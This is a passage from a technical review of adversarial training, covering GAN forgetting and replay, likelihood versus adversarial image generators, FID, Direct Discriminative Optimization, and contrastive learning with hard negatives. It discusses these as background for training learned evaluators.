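| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 85.5% | 85.4% |

With plenty of labels, the bad GAN's advantage was at most a tenth of a percentage point. With few labels, Triple GAN did better, sometimes by a wide margin. The largest gap arose partly because the researchers hand-picked representative digits for Triple GAN's result with 20 labels. With randomly chosen digits, Triple GAN averaged 76.8% over three runs. In one failed run, the labelled 4s looked like 9s, and the generator produced many 9s when it was supposed to produce 4s.

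These results are compatible with Dai and colleagues' theory, which concerns generated images that the classifier has to reject. Once Triple GAN's generator is reliable, its images become additional labelled examples for the classifier. A generated 4 is then a positive example of a 4, so it helps if the image is realistic.

### Forgetting

A GAN's generator keeps changing, and the discriminator usually trains only on its latest samples. When the generator stops producing a certain kind of fake, the density of negatives in the formula for the best discriminator falls to zero for those fakes, and nothing in the training objective keeps their score low any more. The generator may then be able to fool the discriminator with the same kind of fake again.

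Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) observed this cycle in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*. The real data were eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. The generator produced one small clump of points at a time, and the discriminator learned to give high scores to almost anything far from the clump. The clump moved away, the discriminator adjusted, and the clump kept moving around the circle indefinitely. By training step 3,500, the discriminator classified fakes from step 3,000 as real. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the scores of a fixed set of fake images fluctuated seemingly at random up to step 200,000.

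Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, tested forgetting more directly. They trained a GAN on MNIST and collected 70,000 fakes at each of several stages. They then trained a fresh discriminator on each collection in turn, without showing it the earlier ones again. Each time it moved to a new collection, its ability to recognise fakes from the previous one dropped sharply. Elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier collections, reduced the forgetting but did not prevent it.

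Liang and colleagues found that the same method also improved the images from several GANs, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares generated and real images using the features of an image-recognition network, and a lower score is better. On CIFAR-10, FID fell from 41.4 to 34.8 for an older type of GAN and from 27.2 to 25.5 for a stronger one.

Chen and colleagues tried to give the discriminator features that would remain useful as the fakes changed. They added a second task, predicting whether a real image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They then tested the discriminator's features by training a simple classifier on them to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adding the rotation task improved the features. They were much worse when the discriminator learned only the rotation task, so training against the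 generator had taught it something about real objects. However, the researchers had tuned the settings for generating images, which may have disadvantaged the version without a generator.

In text, how the generator picks words can matter more than its training history. Scialom and colleagues trained discriminators to tell human summaries from those of a language model. They varied the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word. At temperature 1, the model picks words in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable word. The table shows the average probability each discriminator gave to a text being human.

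| Discriminator trained on fakes from | Human text | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1, one epoch earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| A mixture, including fully random text | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The discriminator trained at temperature 1 rated text from one epoch (one pass through the training data) earlier only slightly more human than current text, 0.31 against 0.23. But it gave the same model's most probable summaries 0.76, almost as much as human text. It had apparently learned to detect signs of random word choice, which is a source cue, rather than machine writing in general. Training on a mixture fixed much of this but made the discriminator less confident about human text. Scialom and colleagues note that such errors are particularly harmful when the discriminator's output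 serves as a reward, because the most probable texts are often the ones people will use.

### Replaying old fakes

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to keep old fakes and mix them into later training. Thanh-Tung and Tran explain the benefit with a game on a number line. The only real item is at 0, and the generator controls a single fake, which starts to the right of 0. The discriminator they analysed learns a score that falls steadily from left to right. This separates the two points, but everything left of 0 scores even higher than the real item. The fake therefore moves left, passes 0 and keeps going until the slope reverses, so it swings back and forth. If the discriminator also trains on one old fake from the other side, its score develops a peak at 0 and the moving fake settles there.

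Replay had a substantial effect in a larger experiment. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) used a GAN to make computer-rendered pictures of eyes look like photographs without changing where the eyes were looking. With replay, half of the fakes in each discriminator update were new and half came from a store of earlier ones. The researchers then trained another network to estimate gaze direction from the altered pictures and tested it on real photographs. Its average error was 7.8 degrees with replay and 12.2 degrees without. Training on the unaltered pictures gave an error of 11.2 degrees, so without replay the GAN's changes made the pictures slightly worse for training.

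Scialom and colleagues replaced only 1% of the discriminator's training examples with old fakes. Removing this replay only slightly lowered BLEU-4, which measures how much generated text overlaps with human references, from 20.55 to 20.52 for writing questions and from 16.86 to 16.72 for summaries. Their discriminators had forgotten little over one epoch, so there may have been little for replay to fix. The small share of old fakes could also explain why the result differed from the one for the eye pictures.

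Both replay experiments measured the quality of the generator's output, so they are only indirect evidence about the discriminator. They give some support to Bricman's plan to train the evaluator against a mixture of the agent's older tricks. However, Thanh-Tung and Tran warn that the number of stored samples needed to represent past fakes grows exponentially with the data's dimension. They favour penalties on how steeply the discriminator's score changes near or between training points. With one such penalty, the scores of old fake digits stayed consistently below 0.5 without any replay. Neither replay nor these penalties expose the discriminator to tricks that no generator has tried yet, and a new adversary was enough to beat KataGo.

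## Image generators trained with and without an adversary

Bricman did not know how GANs compare with models trained only on good examples. Likelihood training, which uses only good examples, produces models that assign much higher probability to new real images. Adversarial training has often produced more realistic images. Some of the best recent results come from combining the two, training a model first on good examples alone and then briefly against its own samples.

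Most comparisons between GANs and other generators change both the network and the training method, so they can't show which one made the difference. Two experiments from 2017 kept the network the same.

### One network, two training methods

Unlike an ordinary GAN generator, the network described in *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016) provides a formula for the probability of an image, because every step that turns random noise z into an image x can be reversed. The density of an image is

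$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial x}{\partial z}\right|.$$

The last term measures how much the network stretches the space around z. If the network spreads a patch of noise over a region of images twice as large, the density halves. Researchers can train this network by maximum likelihood or as the generator in a GAN, and can calculate exact densities either way.

In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained image generators with and without an adversary on small photographs of celebrities. Their GAN was a Wasserstein GAN, which replaces the discriminator with a critic that outputs a score instead of a probability. The critic learns to score real images as far above generated ones as possible on average, within a limit on how steeply the score can change as the image changes.

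The GAN's faces were more coherent than the likelihood model's. The difference was clearest in a shallow version of the network, which learned only locally coherent patches under likelihood training. But the GAN's densities were very poor. A model that assigns equal probability to every possible image needs 8 bits to encode each colour value of each pixel. The likelihood model needed 4.27 bits for faces outside its training set, while the GAN needed more than 8.

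The GAN gave low densities to all 19,867 faces in the validation set. It had put nearly all its probability on an extremely thin region of image space that excluded real faces. Danihelka and colleagues confirmed this by running real faces backwards through the network to find the noise that would have produced them. The generator draws each noise value from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For real faces, the first two recovered values had standard deviations of 3.95 and 8.96 in the GAN, compared with 1.06 and 1.03 in the likelihood model.

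They attributed the problem to overly correlated pixels, and suggested that a more powerful critic might be needed to detect this. The critic also seemed to limit the generators in another way. When a separate critic measured how far the generated faces were from real ones, a shallow and a deep GAN generator trained with the same kind of critic did about equally well.

Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, ran a similar comparison and added a hybrid that trains on both objectives at once. They judged the samples by the Inception score, which is high if an image classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the images as a whole cover many classes. For handwritten digits, they used a variant called the MODE score.

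| Training | CIFAR-10: bits per dimension (lower is better) | CIFAR-10: Inception score (higher is better) | MNIST: MODE score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 | 7.42 |
| Adversarial | 8.53 | 5.76 | 9.24 |
| Both | 4.21 | 3.90 | 9.37 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the Inception score but assigned images lower densities than a uniform distribution would. The hybrid came between the two methods on both measures. On MNIST, the hybrid did slightly better than either method alone in both likelihood and sample quality, so the two objectives don't always conflict.

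Grover and colleagues also tried a crude model that places a small Gaussian blob around every training image. With a suitable blob size, it beat the Wasserstein GAN on likelihood and sample quality. Its samples are training images with some noise added, so a good sample score can come from memorising the positive examples. The GANs did not appear to be memorising, since they assigned similar densities to training and validation images.

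### Why one method spreads out and the other drops modes

Likelihood and sample quality can disagree because a model that can't match the data exactly has to make some kind of error, and the two measures penalise different errors. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can be calculated in two directions:

$$\text{forward KL} = \mathbb{E}_{data}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{model}(x)}\right], \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \mathbb{E}_{model}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{model}(x)}{p_{data}(x)}\right].$$

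Forward KL averages over real items, and it becomes very large if the model gives some of them almost no probability. Maximum likelihood minimises forward KL, because the model's parameters affect only the $p_{model}$ term. Reverse KL averages over the model's own samples, so it penalises samples that would be rare in the data but only slightly penalises leaving out some of the data.

Suppose the data form two equally common clusters on a number line, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model can produce only one bell curve. It could use a wide curve that covers both clusters or a narrow one that covers only the right-hand cluster. The table also gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN minimises if its discriminator is perfect.

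| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide curve, centred at 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Narrow curve, centred at 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The wide curve does much better under forward KL, and is the best single bell curve by that measure. But a quarter of its samples fall between −1 and 1, where only 2% of the data lie. With images, samples from such a gap may look like blurry mixtures. The narrow curve does better under reverse KL. Its samples are all realistic, but it misses half the data. A peak in a distribution is called a mode, so missing one is called mode dropping.

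The ideal GAN objective, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, explains only part of mode dropping. Researchers often attribute mode dropping to the objective's resemblance to reverse KL, but in this example the divergence is lower for the wide curve. It would be lower for the narrow one if the clusters were much farther apart, at −10 and 10.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) describes another reason a generator may produce images close to only a few of the real ones. A standard discriminator scores real and generated images separately. If one boundary separates all the real images from all the fakes, the generator can succeed by moving every fake just past it, even if they all end up near the same few real images. In a relativistic GAN, the loss instead depends on the difference between the scores of a real image and a fake. This keeps a boundary near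 each real image, so the generator can't succeed while leaving any of them out.

One experiment used images that each combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. With the same small network and the same penalties on steep changes in the discriminator's score, a generator trained with the standard loss produced 693 of the combinations, while one trained with the relativistic loss produced all 1,000. Much of the mode dropping in this experiment therefore came from how the discriminator compared the examples, and changing the loss fixed it without removing the adversary.

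### What FID measures

Most recent comparisons use FID, the distance between the image-recognition features of real and generated images. Its formula uses the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of those features for real (r) and generated (g) images:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature were the position on the number line in the earlier example, the wide curve would have a perfect FID of 0, because it has the same mean and standard deviation as the data. The narrow curve would score about 13.7. Actual FID is more demanding because it uses many features, and a blurry mixture of two objects would probably have unusual values for some of them. But it still compares only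 means and covariances.

FID also depends on the network that supplies the features. Huang and colleagues point out that some GANs use a discriminator already trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection also used to train the FID network. Earlier research had found that this can lower FID without making the images look better to people. On CIFAR-10, one such model, StyleGAN-XL, had a better FID than Huang and colleagues' own GAN (1.85 against 1.96) but lower recall (0.47 against 0.57). Recall measures how much of the variety in the real data a generator covers.

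A low FID therefore shows that a generator's output resembles the data in certain statistics, but not that the model has learned the intended concept. A program that returned random training images would have a very low FID. FID also doesn't measure how a model or its discriminator would score images that the generator never produces, and those scores matter most for an evaluator like Bricman's.

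### Where the flaws in GAN images came from

Bricman counted the artifacts in GAN images as evidence against the oversight league. A persistent artifact reveals a fault in the discriminator only if the discriminator fails to detect it. The discriminator may instead detect the artifact while the generator's architecture makes it hard to remove.

**Checkerboard patterns** come mainly from the architecture. Many generators enlarge an image with a transposed convolution, a layer that spreads each value over a small patch of the larger image. If the patches are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, they overlap at every second pixel. Those pixels receive two contributions and their neighbours only one, which can leave a visible grid. This overlap would also occur in a network trained without an adversary. Huang and colleagues note that careful tuning of the layer doesn't solve the problem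 unless a filter smooths the result, and they enlarge images by interpolation instead.

**Droplets** were blobs resembling drops of water in images from StyleGAN, a GAN for faces. Karras, Laine and colleagues explained them in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2020). One operation in the generator rescaled each feature map separately, which erased information about their relative strengths. The researchers believed that the generator got around this by creating a very strong spike that dominated the rescaling, so that the generator could control the strength of everything else. The droplets disappeared when the researchers removed the operation. The architecture was the cause, but the researchers were puzzled that the discriminator had not stopped the generator from making such a consistent flaw.

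**Spectral traces** are unusual amounts of fine detail that show up when software breaks an image into coarse and fine wave patterns. Both the generator and the discriminator seem to contribute to them. In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021), Schwarz, Liao and Geiger found that different ways of enlarging an image favour different patterns, but that a generator can learn to compensate for the checkerboard effect. They also found that discriminators have trouble with low-magnitude patterns, and that shrinking the image inside the discriminator can weaken the training signal. The overly correlated pixels in the Real NVP experiment may come from a similar weakness.

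In at least some of these cases, the discriminator failed to prevent a flaw, even when it did not cause the flaw. A separate classifier can then use the flaw to help identify an image's source.

### How diffusion models overtook GANs

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to an image. During training, it receives real images with varying amounts of noise and learns to predict the noise. The squared error of its predictions gives a bound on the likelihood, so minimizing that error approximates likelihood training on positive examples alone. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

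*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reported that diffusion models had overtaken GANs at generating images. Its best results at high resolution used guidance, in which a classifier steers each generation step towards an image that it would assign to the requested class. The table shows FIDs for ImageNet, as collected in *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

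| Image size | BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN | Diffusion model | Diffusion model with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 6.95 | 10.94 | 4.59 |
| 512 × 512 | 8.43 | 23.24 | 7.72 |

Without guidance, this diffusion model did worse than the GAN at both sizes. Its advantage with guidance therefore depended partly on a classifier that had learned to tell different kinds of real image apart. The classifier's negative examples were real images from other classes, not images made by an adversary. Diffusion models were also easier to train and scale, although this one needed 250 passes through the network to generate each image, while the GAN needed one.

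Huang and colleagues showed that outdated design had held GANs back. They combined the relativistic loss with penalties on steep changes in the discriminator's score, on both real and generated images. This made training stable enough that they could remove many of StyleGAN2's tricks and use a more modern network. On 256 × 256 faces, their model, R3GAN, reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 4.98 for a diffusion model. On 64 × 64 faces, it reached 1.95, compared with 2.39 for EDM, a strong diffusion model with more than twice as many parameters.

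Some diffusion models still had better FID scores than R3GAN. On CIFAR-10, EDM's published FID was 1.79, compared with 1.96 for R3GAN. On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, a newer diffusion model scored 1.58, compared with R3GAN's 2.09. R3GAN's recall on those images was 0.59, slightly below the roughly 0.63 that many diffusion models achieve. Huang and colleagues had not tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

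### Using a likelihood model as its own discriminator

Direct Discriminative Optimization (DDO) starts with a model that has already trained on positives and makes a frozen copy of it. The copy generates fake images. The original then trains to distinguish real images from these fakes, but there is no separate discriminator network. Instead, the probability that an image is real comes from the densities that the two models give it:

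$$d_\theta(x) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)+p_{ref}(x)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{ref}(x)}\right).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $p_{ref}$ is the frozen copy. The loss is the usual one for a discriminator:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{data}\!\left[\log d_\theta(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{ref}\!\left[\log(1-d_\theta(x))\right].$$

The model becomes a better discriminator only by raising its density on real images relative to its density on the copy's samples. With unlimited capacity, the best discriminator has $p_\theta = p_{data}$, so the improved discriminator is also an improved generator. Zheng and colleagues then make a new frozen copy and repeat.

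This method is noise-contrastive estimation with a frozen copy of the model as the noise. By Goodfellow's 2014 result, the first step of each round is therefore in the same direction as in ordinary likelihood training. The two methods diverge as the model moves away from its copy.

In practice, there is a second difference. Log-densities of images can be in the thousands, which would push σ to 0 or 1 and leave almost no gradient. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by a small number β and give the fakes a separate weight. For a suitable weight, the best model is no longer the data distribution but

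$$p_{\theta^*}(x) \propto p_{data}(x)^{1/\beta}\,p_{ref}(x)^{1-1/\beta}.$$

For example, suppose β is ½ and the copy gives two images the same density, but one is four times as common in the data. The best model would make that image 16 times as likely as the other, overcorrecting the copy's error. The researchers used values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. These would cause a far larger overcorrection if training ran to the end, but the researchers stopped each round early.

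The table shows their results with diffusion models, without guidance. They measured starting FIDs of 1.85 on CIFAR-10 and 1.60 on the smaller ImageNet images, both slightly worse than the published ones.

| Dataset | FID before | FID after | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.79 | 1.30 | 16 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1.58 | 0.97 | 24 |
| ImageNet, 512 × 512 | 1.96 | 1.26 | 28 |

Each round took less than 1% as much training as the original run. Further likelihood training did not improve the CIFAR-10 model and sometimes made it worse, so the gains did not come from extra training alone. The method also worked on models that generate an image piece by piece. For the larger of two such models, FID without guidance fell from 4.74 to 1.79 after two rounds.

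However, the researchers used FID both to choose the models and to evaluate them. In each round with a diffusion model, they tried about 20 combinations of settings, measured FID repeatedly during training and kept the best version for the next round. On CIFAR-10, that meant almost 10,000 measurements. Some of the final improvement may therefore be specific to FID. Selection is unlikely to explain all of it, since the first round alone reduced FID on CIFAR-10 to 1.58.

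The negatives may also have corrected likelihood training's tendency to spread probability too widely, without teaching the model much about images. Results from autoguidance support this interpretation. Autoguidance generates images without a discriminator, by exaggerating the difference between a model and a deliberately worse version of it. On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, it reduced FID from 1.58 to 1.01, nearly as far as DDO did, but it needs a second model whenever it generates an image.

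### Later results for images and language

A team at ByteDance has since made closer comparisons using flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns the direction and speed at which noise should move to become an image. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator to train a network from scratch that was nearly identical to the flow-matching model. Without guidance, the adversarial model had an FID of 3.98 in one step, while the flow-matching model had an FID of 8.30 in 250 steps. With guidance, however, the flow-matching model's best published FID was 2.06, better than the adversarial model's 2.38 in one step. Adversarial training failed completely unless the researchers added a loss that discouraged the generator from moving its noise farther than necessary.

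In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the adversary only to finish training existing flow-matching models. They gave some models ten more epochs of ordinary training as a control.

| Model on ImageNet, 256 × 256 | Original FID | Ten more ordinary epochs | Ten adversarial epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 8.26 | 8.64 | 3.63 |
| JiT | 7.17 | 9.30 | 3.57 |

This is good evidence that the adversarial objective itself caused the gains. The gains were smaller with guidance, where SiT's best FID fell from 2.06 to 1.53 and JiT's only from 1.86 to 1.80. A smaller model trained from scratch learned more slowly with the adversarial method than with flow matching.

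The 2026 paper proposes that ordinary flow matching generalises poorly because it measures errors by squared distance, which treats all directions in image space alike. A discriminator can learn which differences matter for realism. The paper also says that a generator can exploit a fixed network used for this purpose and produce artifacts, which it gives as a reason to keep training the discriminator alongside the generator. It adds that the generator's output may still not match the true distribution, especially for rare kinds of image.

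The team also used GenEval, which comes closer than FID to testing a concept because it checks whether an image contains the objects, colours, numbers and positions that a text prompt asked for. Without guidance and with expanded prompts, adversarial training raised a text-to-image model's score from 0.60 to 0.71, and its score for counting from 0.42 to 0.57. The comparison model had continued ordinary training for the same number of steps. With guidance, the overall score rose from 0.81 to 0.85. These scores measure the generator's images, so they don't show whether its discriminator could judge a prompt and image from another source.

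Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied DDO to language in *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation*, using it to speed up models that fill in many words at once. A student model learned to reproduce in a few steps what its teacher generated in many. The teacher's outputs were the positives, and a frozen copy of the student supplied the negatives. Compared with training on forward KL, DDO made the student's predictions more concentrated after the first stage of generation, and the full method outperformed earlier fast models on mathematics and programming tests. Because the positives came from the teacher rather than from people, this training rewards the student for matching the teacher, including any mistakes the teacher makes often.

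*Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that learns to tell real text from its own output. The discriminator's score is the probability the model assigns to the word "Real". The optimal score follows the same formula as in a GAN, so a false statement could score highly if it is even rarer in the model's current output than in the real text.

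## Contrastive learning of image features

Unlike most work on GANs, contrastive learning aims to produce a useful learner. This learner is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which other programs can use to recognise objects or find similar pictures. Researchers can test these features directly, and they have trained such networks with easy negatives, hard negatives, adversarial negatives and no negatives.

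The usual training task is instance discrimination. A program makes two randomly altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. One copy is the query and the other is the positive. Altered copies of other images serve as negatives, and the network has to pick out the positive. Every copy goes through the same kinds of alteration, so the network can't succeed just by detecting alteration.

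The intended concept is usually the kind of object in the image, but the training labels contain no information about it. Photographs of two different spaniels count as negatives for each other. To find out whether the features capture the kind of object anyway, researchers freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its features, as Chen and colleagues did with discriminators. Unless stated otherwise, the accuracies below are for that classifier on new ImageNet photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes.

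### The InfoNCE loss and its temperature

The network represents each copy by an embedding, a list of numbers scaled so that its length as a vector is 1. The dot product of two embeddings then measures their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. Write $s_+$ for the similarity between the query and the positive, and $s_i$ for the similarity between the query and negative i. The InfoNCE loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}}.$$

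The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the positive. The temperature τ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. Differentiating the loss gives the strength with which training pushes the query away from each negative:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

Only the numerator differs between negatives, so each one's share of the total push is proportional to $e^{s_i/\tau}$. Suppose a query's negatives are one near-duplicate with a similarity of 0.8, ten moderately hard examples at 0.5 and a thousand easy ones at 0. The table shows how the push divides among them.

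| Temperature | The near-duplicate | Ten moderately hard negatives | A thousand easy negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 96.9% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 10.4% | 85.0% |
| 0.07 | 87.1% | 12.0% | 0.9% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the easy negatives together contribute most of the push on the anchor image because there are so many of them. At 0.07, a single negative contributes most of it. This is useful if that negative shows a different kind of object from the anchor and harmful if it shows the same kind.

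### Which negatives matter

Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* with MoCo v2, a contrastive method that uses a long queue of recent image embeddings as negatives. For each query, they ranked the negatives by how similar the current network judged them to be to the query. They then trained new networks using negatives from only part of each ranking.

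Training on only the hardest 5% of negatives brought accuracy within about 0.7 percentage points of the full method. Training on only the next-hardest 5% lowered accuracy by 15 points, and training on only the 5% after that lowered it by 47. A network trained on all the negatives except the hardest 5% lost about 5 points, although it had 19 times as many negatives as the network trained on the hardest 5% alone.

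The hardest 0.1% of negatives had a different effect. Cai and colleagues removed them, then used ImageNet's class labels, which the network never receives, to find out which of them caused this effect.

| Negatives removed | Accuracy at temperature 0.07 | Accuracy at temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.78% | 67.48% |
| The hardest 0.1% | 66.25% | 67.64% |
| All those in the query's class | 66.61% | 68.07% |
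| Those in the hardest 0.1% that share the query's class | 66.43% | 67.67% |
| Those in the hardest 0.1% from other classes | 63.69% | 67.38% |

At the lower temperature, removing the hardest 0.1% of negatives raised accuracy by about 1.5 points. The whole gain came from removing images in the query's own class, which are mislabelled as negatives if the intended concept is the object's class. Removing equally hard negatives from other classes lowered accuracy by about a point, so even the hardest negatives were useful when correctly labelled.

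Without class labels, a program can't separate the two groups. Mined negatives in search present the same problem. The program can either discard the hardest negatives, losing some good ones, or raise the temperature so that no single negative matters much. In this experiment, raising the temperature to 0.2 helped more than any of the removals at 0.07.

Cai and colleagues also checked how closely the negatives were related to the query in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. The hardest 5% were more closely related than the rest, which suggests that the network learns most from telling apart similar kinds of object. But some of the easiest negatives were also closely related to the query. For example, the network placed some pairs of dog breeds almost opposite each other, which the researchers could not explain.

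### Why the loss permits shortcuts

Correct labels and hard negatives do not determine which features the network will use to solve the task. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, studied images with several independent features, such as colour and shape. They call a feature suppressed if the embeddings have the same distribution whatever the feature's value, which makes it impossible to recover the feature from the embeddings.

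With an unlimited number of negatives, and apart from constants, the InfoNCE loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau},$$

where f(x) is the embedding of x, x⁺ is the other copy of the same image and x⁻ is a copy of a random image. The first term is zero when both copies of an image have the same embedding. The second is smallest when the embeddings of different images spread evenly in all directions.

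A network can reach the lowest possible loss using colour alone, if colours vary enough for its outputs to spread evenly in all directions. Recording shape as well would not reduce the loss further, and another network could reach the same minimum using shape alone. Robinson and colleagues proved that, for any feature, some networks with the lowest possible loss keep it and others suppress it. A network can therefore do perfectly on the training task while ignoring the intended concept. The proof assumes an idealised kind of feature whose values spread perfectly evenly, so it doesn't predict what will happen with real photographs.

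Their second result is that hard negatives can make a network suppress a feature. Suppose every negative has the same colour as the query. Colour is then useless for finding the positive, so the network must use something else. Among red images, the loss is lowest when embeddings spread evenly in all directions, and the same is true among blue images. Red and blue images therefore end up with the same distribution of embeddings, so an image's embedding no longer indicates its colour.

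This complicates using an adversary to eliminate wrong rules one after another, because the adversary can just as easily remove features that belong to the intended concept. Ruling out location helped with the stars and moons because location was irrelevant there. But a network that is supposed to recognise ripe tomatoes would be worse off if every negative matched the query's colour, because colour indicates ripeness.

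Robinson and colleagues looked for this trade-off in Trifeature, a collection of artificial images that each combine one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They made the task harder either by lowering the temperature or by sampling harder negatives. Features learned from an easy task captured colour well but shape and texture poorly, while a harder task improved shape and texture at colour's expense. Colour was the natural shortcut, since even an untrained network's features contained a lot of information about it.

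They also trained 33 networks with various settings. Those with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. In pictures of objects with handwritten digits pasted on top, networks with a lower loss tended to recognise the digits better and the objects worse. A researcher who chose the network with the lowest loss could therefore have chosen the one that relied most on a shortcut.

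The size of the trade-off depends on the settings. In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) later trained networks on Trifeature at temperatures of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. Accuracy on colour was 100% at all three, but accuracy on shape was 66%, 81% and 44% respectively. Within this range, making the task harder did not reduce accuracy on colour, but the hardest setting was not the best for shape.

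### An adversary that moves the embeddings

Robinson and colleagues proposed a method called implicit feature modification to make the network learn additional features without losing the ones it has. An adversary moves the embeddings of the positive and the negatives, each by at most a small distance ε, to make the loss as large as possible. Its best move is to shift the positive directly away from the query and every negative directly towards it. The query's embedding has length 1, so the similarities change by exactly ε, and the loss becomes

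$$L_\varepsilon = \log\!\left(1+\sum_i e^{(s_i - s_+ + 2\varepsilon)/\tau}\right).$$

The network trains on the average of this loss and the ordinary one. The formula shows that the adversary is very limited. It adds 2ε to the margin by which the positive must outscore each negative, and it leaves the negatives' weights relative to each other unchanged.

Robinson and colleagues interpret the shifts as removing the features that the network currently relies on. To illustrate this, they looked up the real photographs whose embeddings were closest to the shifted ones. For a positive showing a car, a small shift led to a photograph of a different car of similar colour in a similar pose. A large shift changed the colour, pose and type of vehicle.

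On Trifeature, the method improved colour, shape and texture recognition together at all three temperatures tested. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised MoCo v2's accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, it raised the variance explained in one measure of breathing capacity from 57% to 62%, but made little difference to several other predictions. The modified loss alone worked about as well as the ordinary loss alone, and combining them worked better than either, which suggests that the model learns somewhat different things from each.

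An independent test by Zhang and colleagues was less favourable. They compared the method with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method that takes its negatives from the current batch of images, and with feature dropout, in which an adversary alters the image to disrupt the features the model is using. They also tested their own method, multistage contrastive learning. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier could identify each feature. In the last pair of tasks, each image combined a small photograph with an unrelated handwritten digit.

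| Feature | SimCLR | Implicit feature modification | Feature dropout | Multistage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature: shape | 81% | 99% | 75% | 100% |
| Trifeature: texture | 99% | 99% | 73% | 100% |
| Trifeature: colour | 100% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Faces: black hair | 84% | 82% | 81% | 85% |
| Faces: smiling | 75% | 70% | 89% | 79% |
| Faces: gender | 94% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| Combined images: object | 29% | 11% | 78% | 87% |
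| Combined images: digit | 98% | 99% | 86% | 99% |
| Average | 83% | 82% | 82% | 93% |

Implicit feature modification greatly improved the shape score on Trifeature, but it didn't stop the model from using the digits as a shortcut. Accuracy on the objects fell to 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Feature dropout's stronger adversary did prevent this shortcut, but accuracy on the digits fell by 12 points and all three Trifeature scores got worse. Neither adversary improved the average.

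Zhang and colleagues' own method uses suppression deliberately. It trains an ordinary network, clusters the images by that network's features, and then trains a second network using only negatives from the query's own cluster. These negatives share the features that the first network learned, so the second has to find others. After several stages, the method joins the features of all the networks. In a longer run on the combined images, the fifth-stage network suddenly learned the objects and became worse at the digits, as Robinson and colleagues' second result would suggest, but the joined features retained information about both.

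The comparison somewhat favours the multistage method, which used three networks and 600 epochs of training, while the two adversarial methods used one network and 200 epochs. Still, the rise from 29% to 87% on objects is probably too large for extra training to explain. The multistage method has no adversary. It mines its negatives from existing images and preserves old features by storing them separately.

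### Negatives that are not images

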